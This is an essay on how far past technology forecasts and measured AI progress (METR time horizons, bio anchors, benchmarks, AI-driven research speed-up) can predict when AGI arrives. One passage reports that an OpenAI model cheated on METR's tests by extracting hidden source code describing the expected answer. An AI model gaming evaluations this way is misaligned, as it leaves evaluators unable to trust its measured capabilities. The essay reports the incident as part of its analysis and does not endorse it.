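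In the 1890s, people still used flight as a standard example of the impossible. Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* quotes Wilbur Wright saying so, and FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness* quotes the *Washington Post* stating flatly in 1897 that "man can't fly". But by 1901, experimenters had made many glides on curved wings, and Hiram Maxim had built a steam engine weighing only eight pounds per horsepower. Inventors still lacked reliable figures for the lift of a wing and a good method of steering. The glider that Wilbur and his brother Orville tested that summer produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes turned in the opposite direction to the one Wilbur intended.

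Wilbur's discouraged forecast after those tests survives in three versions. His own account, reproduced in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, says that men would fly, but not "within our lifetime". According to Aviation Quotations, he said in a 1908 speech in Paris that he had told Orville it would take fifty years. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and Time repeats that version as fact. The first two versions are consistent, since Wilbur was 34 in 1901. The third would make him wrong by a factor of 500 instead of 25.

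Other forecasters disagreed just as widely. In his 1901 article *Is the Airship Coming?*, the astronomer Simon Newcomb said the answer depended first on making "the requisite scientific discoveries". He also claimed, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, to have shown that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances by air. In October 1903, after the scientist Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River, the *New York Times* joked that success might take one million to ten million years, based on how long birds had needed to evolve wings. Newcomb wrote that month that people might never solve the problem, but Today in Science History also records his caveat that past experience did not prove they never would.

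The novelist H. G. Wells did much better. In *Anticipations* (1901), he wrote that an aeroplane would fly and land safely long before 2000, and very probably before 1950.

The Wrights built a wind tunnel that autumn, measured the lift of many small model wings, and solved the steering problem in 1902 with a movable rudder. On 17 December 1903, their powered machine flew 852 feet. It was made of wood and cloth and had a petrol engine, so Newcomb had been wrong even about what known materials could do. The missing discoveries were better measurements and a method of control.

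Wells's range contained the outcome, but a range calculated from the years of failure might not have. If a forecaster in 1901 had used the formula m/(m + n) and counted from Cayley's letter of 1809, her 80% interval would have run from 10 to about 830 years and missed the flight. Counting from Otto Lilienthal's first glides in 1891 would have given her an interval of 1 to 90 years, which contained it.

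In 1901, hardly anyone could have known that powered flight was two years away. Octave Chanute, an engineer who followed flying experiments around the world, watched the Wright brothers' glides that year and told them their results were better than anyone's before, but Wilbur considered them a failure. According to Dayton History Books, belief in flying machines in France was at its lowest just before Chanute gave a speech there about the Wrights' work. Three months after the powered flight, Chanute wrote in The Popular Science Monthly (1904) only of "dawnings of two possible solutions", one of which was the balloon.

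### The nuclear chain reaction

By 1933, physicists knew from the masses of atoms that nuclei contained enormous energy, but they had no practical way to release it. Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, gave a speech in Leicester on 11 September that year. *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine".

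A newspaper did report the quotation, but Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired particles at nuclei. Most of the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. He was right about that method. The historian John Jenkin has pointed out that Rutherford privately advised a senior British defence official to keep an eye on the subject, so he may have been less certain than he sounded in public.

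Leo Szilard read the report in London and soon thought of another method. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, the reaction could sustain itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work. He tried several without success. On 21 December 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that there was no longer any point in keeping it. That week, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported from Berlin the results that led to the discovery of nuclear fission in uranium.

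Early in 1939, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". By Szilard's account, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi answered ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Less than four years later, on 2 December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

Fermi privately put the chance that a chain reaction was possible at 10%, and a single success cannot show that this estimate was unreasonable. But 10% is a much higher chance than his word "remote" suggested, so anyone who had heard only that word would have been badly prepared.

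A forecast of 5 to 50 years made in September 1933 would have included the actual outcome. But before December 1938, nobody could have known that the decisive experiment was close. Szilard had more reason to believe in a chain reaction than almost anyone else, and he gave up just as the evidence was arriving. In early 1939, several laboratories found that each fission released more than one neutron on average. From then on, physicists could calculate roughly what a reactor would need.

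### Fusion power

Fusion seemed much better understood when people began making forecasts about it. Physicists had explained in the 1930s how stars get energy by joining light nuclei, and the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. At a United Nations conference in August 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades.

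Early fusion researchers did not know how to confine a gas at around a hundred million degrees for long enough to get useful energy from it. The gas, called a plasma, escaped from magnetic fields in ways they had not expected. In January 1958, British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion through heat, and John Cockcroft, who ran the laboratory, said he was 90% certain. The scientists withdrew the claim within months, after finding that another process had produced the neutrons they had detected.

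Later fusion planners made their forecasts depend on funding. In 1976, the US energy research agency set out five levels of spending. The highest was supposed to produce a demonstration power plant by 1990, while the lowest might never produce one. By the mid-1980s, actual spending had fallen below the lowest level, so the plan's failure doesn't show whether more money would have been enough.

In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target that had received 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid. As of 2026, no fusion plant sells electricity. ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France, is scheduled to start experiments in 2039 with the fuel a power plant would use. Some private companies promise power plants much sooner.

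A range of 5 to 50 years from 1955 expired in 2005. The formula based on years without success would have done even worse. If a forecaster in 1955 had counted from 1951, when American government funding began, her 80% interval would have ended after only 36 years, in 1991.

Fusion researchers also had an agreed measure of how close they were to a working power plant, which AGI researchers lack. It combines the plasma's temperature, its density and how well it holds heat, and physicists can calculate the value a power plant needs. The best results improved more than a thousandfold between the 1960s and the 1990s. The measure still did not give a reliable date for fusion power, because progress also depended on funding and on engineering that it left out.

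### Spaceflight

In 1903, the Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed mathematically that a liquid-fuel rocket could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that this was 41 years before the first rocket reached space. It also credits the writer Arthur C. Clarke with describing satellites that could relay signals around the world about 19 years before they existed.

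Epoch AI uses these examples to defend exploratory engineering, which uses known science to work out whether a future machine is possible. But people can know that a machine is possible without knowing when it will be built. In a letter to *Wireless World* in February 1945, Clarke guessed that his satellite was perhaps half a century away, more than twice the actual wait. Epoch AI says that such work aims to show a plausible path to a technology, not to predict exactly when it will exist.

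One of the best-known failed forecasts about space concerned money as well as science. In January 1956, Richard Woolley, Britain's newly appointed Astronomer Royal, dismissed space travel as "utter bilge". In a longer version of his remarks, printed in *Time*, he doubted anybody would ever pay for it and said telescopes would be a better use of the money. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite 21 months later, and the United States then spent about $25 billion on landing people on the Moon.

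Some later forecasts were too optimistic about funding. In August 1969, Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Moon rocket, presented a plan to land people on Mars in 1982. The American government chose not to fund it, and nobody has yet gone to Mars. Von Braun knew far more about rockets than Tsiolkovsky had, but his date depended on a political decision that engineers could not predict with calculations.

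A commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay argued that AGI is different because it offers large and immediate economic rewards. The sums investors are spending on AI support this and make a failure like von Braun's less likely for now, but investors may lose patience if the rewards take too long.

### Whether a wide range would have worked

The table shows how long each technology took after a well-known forecast or design. It includes Chanute's 1880 remark to American civil engineers that some of those in the room might live to see men fly safely.

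| Starting point | Event | Wait | Which range contains it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon, about 1250 | Powered flight | about 650 years | 100 to 1,000 years |
| Cayley, 1809 | Powered flight | 94 years | Neither |
| Chanute, 1880 | Powered flight | 23 years | 5 to 50 years |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Powered flight | 2 years | Neither |
| Tsiolkovsky, 1903 | Rocket in space | 41 years | 5 to 50 years |
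| Szilard, 1933 | Chain reaction | 9 years | 5 to 50 years |
| Fermi, 1939 | Chain reaction | under 4 years | Neither |
| Clarke, 1945 | Relay satellite | 19 years | 5 to 50 years |
| Bhabha, 1955 | Fusion power | over 71 years | Not 5 to 50 years |
| Von Braun, 1969 | People on Mars | over 57 years | Not 5 to 50 years |

Of the eight waits that have ended, four fall within "5 to 50 years" and one within "100 to 1,000 years". Six fall within Toby Ord's much wider interval for transformative AI, 3 to 100 years. The waits for fusion power and a landing on Mars could still end inside or outside that interval. This supports the reply to Landau-Taylor, since a sufficiently wide range would usually have contained the actual wait. The support is weak because four of the rows concern a single invention and people remember these forecasts partly because of what happened next.

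Whether a forecast is right also depends on which event it is judged by. Tsiolkovsky's work came 41 years before a rocket reached space and 58 years before a person did, so a forecast of "spaceflight in 5 to 50 years" would have been right about the rocket but wrong about the person.

### Scoring forecasts in bulk

Systematic studies avoid some of these problems by scoring whole lists of forecasts, including the unremarkable ones. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel had judged fewer than half of them to be good and timely forecasts. If "very likely" meant a probability of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

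About 80% of their forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the long, steady fall in the cost of the underlying technology. Forecasters could extend that trend without knowing how engineers would keep it going.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference in 2018 when they assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons.

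In 2013, Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues tested whether nine features of a technology forecast were related to its accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods and when they covered shorter periods.

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed evidence from past forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and learned less than he had hoped about forecasts ten or more years ahead. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, and few came with probabilities. The difficulty of the questions was also hard to judge. Someone who forecasts that computers will get cheaper should be right more often than someone who forecasts a cure for cancer, even if the second is the better forecaster. The strongest evidence of forecasting skill came from tournaments in which most questions were settled within about a year.

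These studies show that people have usefully forecast the timing of new technology decades ahead, particularly in computing. But most of the forecasts studied concerned improvements to existing technology or inventions whose basic science was known. The studies provide much less evidence about inventions that still need a discovery nobody can describe, which is the case Landau-Taylor's argument fits best.

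### Forgotten failures and memorable mistakes

History books describe many more successful inventions than abandoned ones, which makes invention look faster than it is. Suppose a hundred projects each have a 1% chance of success every year. The average wait for all hundred would be 100 years. But after fifty years, about 40 have succeeded, with an average wait of 23 years, and a historian who studied only those would conclude that such work usually takes a few decades.

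Davidson listed some of the best examples of rapid and dramatic technical progress. In the Open Philanthropy discussion, he says that even these took more than fifty years on average, and that the list leaves out the many projects that failed. He used this as evidence against the early optimism of Laplace's rule. Epoch AI similarly admits that it chose Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to illustrate its point, and that the picture might look much worse if people could see all the failed attempts.

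Famous quotations can make expert doubt look like a sign of approaching success. People repeat Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" because he turned out to be wrong, but they have little reason to repeat the remarks of sceptics who turned out to be right. Some of the quotations are also unreliable. Fermi supposedly said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years away, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the story, admitted that he had no citation for it.

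Successful forecasts need the same caution, because quoting only a forecaster's successes can make him look far more reliable than he was. In *The World Set Free*, a novel published in 1914, Wells had a scientist find the key to atomic energy in 1933, the year of Szilard's idea, and dated the first atomic engine to 1953. Both dates look uncanny. But in *Anticipations*, the book in which he was right about aeroplanes, Wells also wrote that he couldn't imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocate its crew and sink.

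Knowing how history turned out can also affect forecasters' estimates of what people should have expected. Davidson acknowledges that this may have happened to him, because he chose his range for the first-trial probability knowing that nobody had built AGI by 2020. If that knowledge influenced him, he says, the range is too low, because it already reflects the failures to build AGI that his model then counts again.

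### The choice of comparison

Even with a complete and accurate history, forecasters would have to decide which inventions resemble AGI. *Some examples of technology timelines* describes several possibilities. Weather forecasts improved gradually and in public until they were very good. Speech recognition also improved for years, but it seemed to arrive suddenly because a system that gets 75% of words right is barely usable, while one that gets 95% right is useful almost everywhere. Nuclear weapons came out of a secret project and were vastly more powerful than any earlier weapon.

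The forecast depends on which earlier technology AGI resembles. If it resembles speech recognition, today's systems could become useful very soon even though they fail in important ways. If it resembles fusion, decades of measured improvement could still leave the hardest engineering undone. If it resembles the nuclear chain reaction, AGI could seem remote until a single experiment changed estimates within weeks.

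Studies of past forecasts give the strongest reason to prefer one comparison over another. Forecasts about computing did well because they followed a trend that continued for decades. If AGI needs only more of what has already improved AI, forecasts of AGI belong in the same group, and its date should be easier to predict than that of most inventions. But the success of computing forecasts is much weaker evidence that AGI's date can be predicted if AGI needs an idea like fission, which no trend in earlier physics would have revealed.

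## What measured AI progress can and cannot say about the distance left

Test scores, training budgets and the length of the tasks that AI can complete have all risen for years, giving forecasters trends like the ones that helped past forecasters of computing. Researchers can measure how far AI has come and how fast it is improving, but they can't work out from this when it will reach AGI, because nobody knows what level of performance amounts to AGI.

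Forecasters have tried to set a threshold for human-level AI in two main ways. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain. More recently, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has based its threshold on the length of the tasks an AI must be able to complete. Both forecasts depend more on how fast AI approaches the threshold than on where the threshold is.

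### What a rising score measures

Even the speed of AI progress is hard to define, because different measures can disagree. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers lower perplexity during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. While perplexity was flat, AI systems went from completing software tasks that take people minutes to completing tasks that take hours. Zvi attributes that progress to what OpenAI did after pretraining, including teaching models to reason.

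Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on its vertical axis. A forecaster could extend the line to 2030 and still not know whether a system at that level could run a laboratory.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no test of AI has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming at any starting temperature. A model with a higher score is probably better, but the score doesn't show how much better. He gives the example of a test of making scientific breakthroughs, where any success at all would transform the world and further increases in the success rate would matter much less. If he is right, nobody has the scale needed to support claims that AI is "accelerating" or "hitting a wall".

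### Biological anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 account of her report, she estimated how much computation the human brain performs, and then how much computing it would take to train a neural network that performs the same amount. The training would have taken far more computing than anyone could afford in 2020, so she estimated when it would become affordable as algorithms improved, chips got cheaper and companies spent more.

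Nobody knew which biological comparison was right, so Cotra used several, including the human lifetime and animal evolution, which Davidson also used. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of life come to roughly 10^24 operations, only ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The figure for evolution was far larger.

Between these were estimates for training a brain-sized network, which depended on how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well. Training takes about 30 million times as much computing if the network gets feedback once a year rather than every second. Cotra weighted each comparison, and her forecast centred on the 2050s.

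Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much a computer needs, because the two use it so differently. He also expected researchers to find new methods whose effects no steady rate of improvement could represent. For example, no amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900, but a modest sum would have in 1920. He concluded that AGI would probably arrive before the 2050s, because either existing methods would work before then or researchers would find better ones.

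Some readers of the 2022 account agreed that AGI needed new ideas but drew the opposite conclusion. In comments published by Astral Codex Ten, one treated Cotra's date as a lower bound, because enough computing power doesn't help without the right method. Yudkowsky's argument brings the forecast forward only if existing methods would eventually succeed. If they can't, the date depends entirely on when someone finds the new ideas, which could take more than thirty years.

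### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander concludes that Cotra was right about most of what her critics attacked. AI improved mainly through more computing power and more efficient use of it, and companies built data centres at close to the rate she expected. But he thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

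Cotra's largest error was assuming that better algorithms would make computing about 30% more effective each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Later research showed that progress on hard tasks can be ten times as fast as progress on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system had become easy. She had said that algorithmic progress was the part of her forecast she had researched least.

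The table shows how much the error mattered. Alexander describes the distance as about a trillionfold (10¹²) increase in effective computing, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. Growth is held constant for simplicity.

| Assumption | Growth in effective computing per year | Time to cover a trillionfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's expectation | 3.6 times | 22 years |
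| Algorithms improve by 68% a year, as in the image-recognition study | 4.7 times | 18 years |
| Algorithms improve by 200% a year | 8.3 times | 13 years |
| All growth rates as observed from 2020 to 2025 | 10.7 times | 12 years |

The size of the gap mattered less. Making it a thousand times larger would add about five years to the first row and about three to the last. Alexander found that using only the most plausible biological comparison barely changed Cotra's date.

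John Crox reran Davidson's later, 2023 version of the model with the observed growth rates, and its forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander remarks that the new date matches current opinion, but this agreement is not an independent check, because the people who now expect AGI around 2030 have watched the same growth. Nobody can check the model's estimate of what AGI requires until AGI arrives.

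Cotra's forecast was also too narrow, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that it would be too narrow because the model used a single value for each uncertain quantity, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using ranges instead would have shown how much the forecast depended on these quantities.

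In a discussion published by Astral Codex Ten, a commenter suggested that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that only one suitable study existed at the time, and that even a generous reading of it would have given a date that was much too late. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022, she made about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date in other ways. Neither could prove what had influenced her, which is a problem for any forecast with this many adjustable parts.

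### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by how long people take to do the tasks the systems can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

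METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

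A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do every two-day job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR also times people who are new to the project, and someone familiar with it would often be much faster. A long task in METR's sense is more like repairing a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

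The horizon also depends on how much reliability the user needs. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. On a logistic curve, that fourfold difference implies that the odds of success roughly halve each time task length doubles, which would put the 99% horizon at only about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, but it expects them to follow a similar trend.

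METR warns that its tasks do not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, but only to 31 out of 228. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit.

Cheating also makes AI progress harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The test result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

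ErnestScribbler's independent *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found the trend's growth rate more reliable than the horizon estimates. He recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He couldn't test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its fastest people. If it had, the longest tasks would look easier than they are, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

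### From a horizon to a date

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". To get a date from this measure, forecasters have to choose the time horizon at which AI could do the work that matters. Alexander says the team guessed that AI could seriously speed up its own improvement at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, though the equivalent on METR's chart might be very different.

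Suppose the 50% horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, and a work-year is 2,000 hours. A work-month is then about 167 hours, or 10.4 times the present horizon. Reaching it takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months. The same calculation gives the time to reach the other thresholds.

| How horizons grow | One work-month | One work-year | 100 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 14 months | 28 months | 54 months |
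| Doubling every 7 months | 24 months | 49 months | 95 months |
| Doubling every 12 months | 41 months | 84 months | 163 months |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% longer | 15 months | 38 months | 106 months |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | 12 months | 21 months | 30 months |

In the first row, raising the required horizon from one work-month to 100 work-years multiplies it by 1,200 but delays the date by only 41 months. If we count from spring 2026, the three dates are spring 2027, summer 2028 and autumn 2030. Someone could therefore know almost nothing about the required horizon and still forecast a date within about three and a half years.

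This precision comes entirely from assuming that the trend continues. A horizon of 100 work-years needs almost fourteen more doublings, which the past trend doesn't guarantee. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes the roughly tenfold annual growth in horizons partly to developers rapidly increasing the share of their computing spent on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. That share can't exceed 100%, so the essay's author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. He still thought the current pace suggested a median of about three years to AGI.

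In the last row, each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months and the forecast hardly depends on where the finish line is. The first *AI 2027* model gave considerable weight to a curve of this kind. In 2025, titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, criticised the model for resting on little evidence. Its developers replied that growth must speed up at some point if AI is ever to match people on tasks of any length. They accepted some of the criticisms and later published a new model. Their reply gives a reason to expect faster growth eventually, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity.

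The AI Futures team also tried to allow for what the tests leave out. One version of its forecast started from the date when AI would master a set of research engineering tasks. It then added time for each known difference between those tasks and real work, and more time for differences nobody had listed.

The right size for that allowance depends on what AI still lacks. If real work is simply harder and requires a horizon a thousand times longer, ten more doublings would cover the difference in 40 months. If AGI needs a new idea, longer horizons might never produce it, and at the earlier rate of one discovery per decade, a single missing idea would add ten years on average.

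In the comments on his retrospective, Alexander defended relying on the trend. He suggested that a forecaster with no special knowledge could give equal chances to progress being slower than the trend, roughly on it, or faster. That would put the chance of AGI within five to ten years at about 66%. A reader replied that the whole basis of the forecast might be wrong, which could add decades or even centuries.

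A forecaster can combine the two positions. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that horizons reach 100 work-years by the end of 2030, and a 70% chance that this would be enough for AGI. Together these give 42%. If she otherwise puts the chance of AGI by then at 10%, the remaining 58% adds 6 points, for a total of 48%. To get down to the roughly 2% that "100 to 1,000 years" allows for the next fifty years, she would have to be almost certain either that the trend will fail or that it measures the wrong thing.

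### Clean tests and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that their own staff gave to AI agents. Naam uses these rates to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

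The forty-fold gap is 5.3 doublings, so it would delay a forecast by only about 21 months at the recent pace. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth quickly makes up such differences. His other claim matters more to the forecast. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, every date in the table should be later.

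Progress looks different on OpenAI's longer tasks. Its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The odds of success have risen nearly threefold, from 0.30 to 0.85. If b is 1 in METR's formula, the horizon rises in proportion to the odds, so it has doubled about every four and a half months. This is a rough calculation, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. But both trends could be real, because agents can get much better at long tasks while still falling short of 80% success on short ones.

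METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends there, but METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten.

On 20 November 2026, METR addressed another weakness by publishing results from a harder set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical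 arguments less well than people did.

Reinforcement learning may explain why AI does better on software tasks than on tasks that require judgement. A computer can check thousands of attempted programs in an hour and reward the ones that work, but it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was worth choosing. If progress depends on quick and reliable checking, the trend on software tasks is weak evidence of how fast judgement will improve. Designing a useful test is also close to the work AI researchers do, so AI's failure at it is probably relevant to AGI.

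### When tests built to expose a gap fall

Some benchmarks are designed to test abilities that AI seems to lack. One is the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles whose rules a system has to discover. When the foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best AI models scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

That figure depends on the harness, the software that passes the puzzle to the model and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and reached 99.9% only with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI. Live Science reports that Astra also beat the human standard for efficient action on 96% of levels. The lower score is a better measure of the model alone, though the higher one is some evidence of what a developer can build. Both are far above the level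 of six months earlier.

The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, similarly rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because between them Epoch AI issued a corrected set after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers.

A more striking result came from outside any benchmark. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Anthropic has since shortened the proof from 17.4 million to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Mathematicians still have to check whether people stated the theorem correctly, because the computer can't.

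One reader who commented on Cotra's forecast expected AGI to need a new paradigm. He said he would accept the time it took to solve any of five famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, as a guide to how long such a change takes. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis stands, solving it took less than five years. He could then conclude either that AI can make the kind of leap he thought was missing, or that even this problem never required one.

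The results on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath can be read in the same two ways. The gaps may have been smaller than people thought, or the tests may have missed them. The ARC Prize Foundation favours caution because its puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike real life. Users' experience of the newest models somewhat supports the second reading. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wants.

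The second reading also limits what a sceptic can consistently claim, however. If a score of 0.5% in March was evidence of a missing ability, then a high score in September has to be evidence against one. Suppose she thought in March that if AI passed within a year, there was an 80% chance that the test's successors would have no important gap left to find, but only a 20% chance if it failed. She then has to change her forecast when AI passes. She can avoid this only by saying that the test was never much evidence either way, and in that case she shouldn't have cited the low score as a reason for doubt.

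### AI that speeds up AI research

Every row of the table except the last assumes that AI doesn't accelerate its own development. In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of whether it does. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining test scores, training data and interviews with employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Its main figure, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, is 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration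 to AI. METR called that share very uncertain.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also admits that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public data also fit other interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced its larger Mythos models, and that growth afterwards was about 1.63 times as fast as before. Such a jump happens once, so forecasts shouldn't project it forward. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR warns that its index covers easily checked tasks, and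 that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The result still surprised people who follow AI closely. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi places Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Yet by Naam's account, AI in that scenario would by now complete tasks lasting months, well beyond the 30 to 40 hours in one recent estimate for the most capable public models. If both comparisons are right, the length of tasks AI can complete and the speed of AI research are less closely linked than they are in the scenario.

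Anthropic has set a warning line at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August its models hadn't reached it. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the new report shows that they have reached it.

A doubling of speed doesn't mean that further doublings will follow. Employees told METR in informal polls that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, but they illustrate how a large gain on some tasks can produce a small one overall. If AI makes 55% of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research overall goes twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, research would go only 2.2 times as fast. It can accelerate beyond that only if AI takes on more of the remaining 45%. METR saw no sign of a major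 bottleneck in the next twelve months, but said it wasn't confident about this.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting the speed-up from AI twice. If research at all the leading developers went twice as fast from now on, horizons might double every two months instead of four, and they would reach 100 work-years in 27 months instead of 54. But developers were already using AI to write code while METR was measuring the four-month trend, so that trend includes part of the speed-up.

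For someone who thinks AGI needs discoveries no one has made yet, the most important question is whether AI speeds up new ideas as well as engineering. OpenAI's researchers say people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to iXBT. Those who worked on safety and post-training credited people with all of them. Some pretraining specialists had developed solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another believed he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

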